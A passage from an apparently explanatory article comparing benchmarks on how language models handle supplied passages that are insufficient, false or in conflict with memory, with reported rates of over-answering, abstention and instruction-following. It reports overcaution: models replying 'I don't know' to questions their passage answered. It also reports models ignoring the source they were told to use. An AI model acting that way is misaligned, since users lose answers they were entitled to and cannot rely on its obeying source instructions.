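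Adding passages made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that change is desirable, because many of the passages contained the answer. But all the models often gave wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

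Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, apply the stricter rule. They pair each question with a sufficient passage and a copy in which the key information has been changed so that the answer is missing. Over-answering is the share of insufficient passages on which a model gives any answer, and over-abstention is the share of sufficient passages on which it declines. Here are 5 of their 39 results:

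| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

By a count of the published figures, 34 of the 39 models over-answered more often than they over-abstained. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning increased over-answering in 10 of them. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-9B, where reasoning lowered the over-answering rate from 32.1% to 17.3%.

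When a passage is insufficient to answer a question, Joren and colleagues count a correct answer as a success, while Zhang and colleagues count it as an error they call "internal knowledge leakage". A model that became better at recalling facts could therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second. Training doesn't easily remove the trade-off between over-answering and over-abstention. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on more examples with answers, the models answered better but also over-answered more. Training on more examples of abstention had the reverse effect.

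### A test of the truth standard

Huang and colleagues ask each question twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o was right 96.0% of the time with true passages and 23.3% with false ones, an average of 59.7%. Its closed-book accuracy was 90.7%, so it would have scored that by ignoring every passage. But the ordinary prompt told it to use the supplied text, so in many of the answers marked wrong for being untrue, the model was following its instructions.

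A different prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TriviaQA with false passages from 12.3% to 48.0%, while its accuracy with true ones barely changed (96.0% to 96.3%). This prompt included a warning that the passage might be wrong and an instruction for the model to use its own judgement, and it placed the passage after the question. The comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the new order.

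On Natural Questions, the same change came at a price. Accuracy with false passages rose from 10.3% to 50.0%, but accuracy with true ones fell from 88.7% to 82.0%. Which prompt is better then depends on how many passages are true. If *q* is that share, the two prompts are equally accurate when

$$88.7q + 10.3(1 - q) = 82.0q + 50.0(1 - q)$$

This gives *q* = 0.86, so the ordinary prompt is more accurate when more than 86% of the passages are true, and the warning is more accurate when fewer are. Huang and colleagues' average assumes that half of the passages are false, which may suit a test of resistance to misinformation but not a well-kept company archive.

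### Tests of the instruction standard

Wu and colleagues combine three instructions with three kinds of passage. The expected answer changes with both:

| Instruction | Passage agrees with memory | Passage conflicts with memory | Passages are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | The shared answer | The passage's answer | "I don't know" |
| Passages first, then memory | The shared answer | The passage's answer | The remembered answer |
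| Memory first, then passages if unsure | The shared answer | The remembered answer | The remembered answer |

The test covered two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, and a question counted as correct only if the model gave the expected answer in all nine cells. No model reached 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes came close to 0%. This rule is very strict, since a model that was right 92% of the time in each cell, independently of the other cells, would pass on only 47% of the questions.

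When passage and memory agreed, the instruction to use only the passages lowered accuracy by up to 17 points. Wu and colleagues read samples of questions that a model got wrong under this instruction but right under the others. Between 52% and 98% of the wrong replies were "I don't know", even though the model had a relevant passage. So besides excluding memory, strict wording makes models refuse questions that the passage answers.

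When the passage conflicted with memory, the same instruction raised the Qwen models' accuracy on HotpotQA by up to about 20 points and lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 10, compared with the instructions that let the models use memory.

### Tasks that call for memory

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) keep the conflict the same and change the task. They first ask a model a question in different ways to establish which of several answers it gives from memory. They then supply a passage that agrees with that answer, contradicts it plausibly, or contradicts it implausibly. The model may have to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory, or report both answers.

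When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible conflicting passage and 33.7% with a plausible conflicting passage. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible conflicting passage than with an agreeing one. So GPT-5.2 sometimes used the source it was told to ignore, whether that was the passage or its memory. Conflict hardly affected its performance on the copying task.

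The drop to 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 didn't follow the instruction, but we can infer little from it about how often a passage made the model state something false. Sun and colleagues took the plausible passages from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, so many of the answers they marked wrong were acceptable ones that differed from the model's original answer.

They also tried to make the conflicting passages more persuasive. Adding an explanation of the contradiction helped models that had to answer from the passage but harmed those that had to answer from memory. Repeating the passage gave a similar benefit with less harm.

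Model judges can apply the wrong standard too. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and the answer repeated this advice, as the task required. GPT-4o should have graded the answer by the passage standard, but it applied the truth standard and marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

### Changing only the instruction

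In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata, whose other tests appear in the section on test design, ran an experiment that varied the instruction. Five models answered 100 PopQA questions, each with a one-sentence document containing a false answer. One prompt told them to answer "Based ONLY on the following document". The other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

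The published rate of following the document was 100% for every model with the document-only prompt and ranged from 6% to 71% with the own-knowledge prompt. These rates seem to leave out replies that matched neither the document nor the model's original answer. The counts implied by the paper's rates for each popularity group reproduce all five overall rates if such replies are excluded. The last three columns show how the 100 questions split under the own-knowledge prompt, based on these counts.

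| Model | Published rate, own-knowledge prompt | Document's answer | Original answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The main finding still holds after this correction. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving the document's answer, and DeepSeek still gave it most of the time. But Gemini gave its original answer on fewer than half of the questions. The warning about errors may also have contributed, since only one of the prompts included it.

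GPT-5.5 followed this instruction far better than GPT-5.2 followed Sun and colleagues' version. The two tests used different texts as well as different models, and a single sentence with a randomly chosen name is easier to reject than a full passage supporting an acceptable answer.

Given the same kind of sentence and no instruction about sources, these five models had adopted the false answer 85% to 99% of the time, so their default is close to the passage standard. A reliance rate measured without an instruction mostly reflects that default, and for three of these models it is almost no help in predicting whether they can resist a false document when asked to.

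### Scoring "I don't know"

Ordinary accuracy gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Zhu and colleagues instead give +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

Suppose model F answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model G answers only 60 and gets 54 right. F has the higher accuracy, at 70% against 54%. By the exam rule, F scores 70 − 30 = 40 and G scores 54 − 6 = 48. If coverage is the share of questions a model answers and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, then

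$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - 2 \times \text{risk})$$

Under this rule, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *w* points, the threshold is *w* / (1 + *w*). A penalty of 3, which might suit medical questions, raises the threshold to 75%.

Zhu and colleagues report the following results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompted method included the option to reply "I don't know".

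| Method | Coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the passage is right, then choose a source | 99.2% | 53.8% | −7.6 |
| Answer from the passage | 72.9% | 36.4% | 19.8 |
| Warn the model that the passage may be wrong | 59.8% | 28.8% | 25.4 |
| SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% | 43.9 |

A system that never answered would score 0 and beat the first method. SABER answered more questions than the model with the warning but made fewer errors, because its classifiers better predicted which answers would be wrong.

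Joren and colleagues combine a model's own confidence with a label for whether the passage is sufficient. Among the questions a model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. They advise against abstaining on every insufficient passage, because that would discard the many correct answers models give in those cases.

The exam rule doesn't determine which standard to use. With the altered passage, the answer "Germany" scores −1 by the passage standard and +1 by the truth standard, while an abstention scores 0 by both.

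### What instructions can and cannot settle

Much of the disagreement arises because tests don't specify what the questioner wants. Hardly anyone would dispute the right response if the prompt specified whether to give the document's answer or name the country the United States actually fought. The disagreement between Joren and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues would also mostly disappear if the prompt specified whether, when the document lacks the answer, the model should say "I don't know" or give an answer clearly labeled as coming from memory.

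However, instructions can't identify which source is right. "Use the more reliable source" only restates the truth standard and leaves the model to judge. A model can judge a claim about a famous war fairly well, but it has no basis for rejecting a wrong figure in a private contract. In that case, following the passage is usually the model's best way of being right, so the passage and truth standards lead to the same behaviour.

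Following the passage and answering accurately really conflict when the user says nothing about sources, the passage is false, and the model has good reason to think so. Reporting both answers is a sensible compromise in a conversation, but not when a program needs a single name for a database field.

The case is harder when the user tells the model to follow a document without knowing that the document is wrong. Someone who asks for toothache advice "only from this page" presumably assumes that the page is sound, and wouldn't want to be told to use motor oil. Supporters of the passage standard can reply that a model that silently corrects documents hides their errors from the people who maintain them. That matters for an archive that someone audits, but much less for a patient who will act on the answer.
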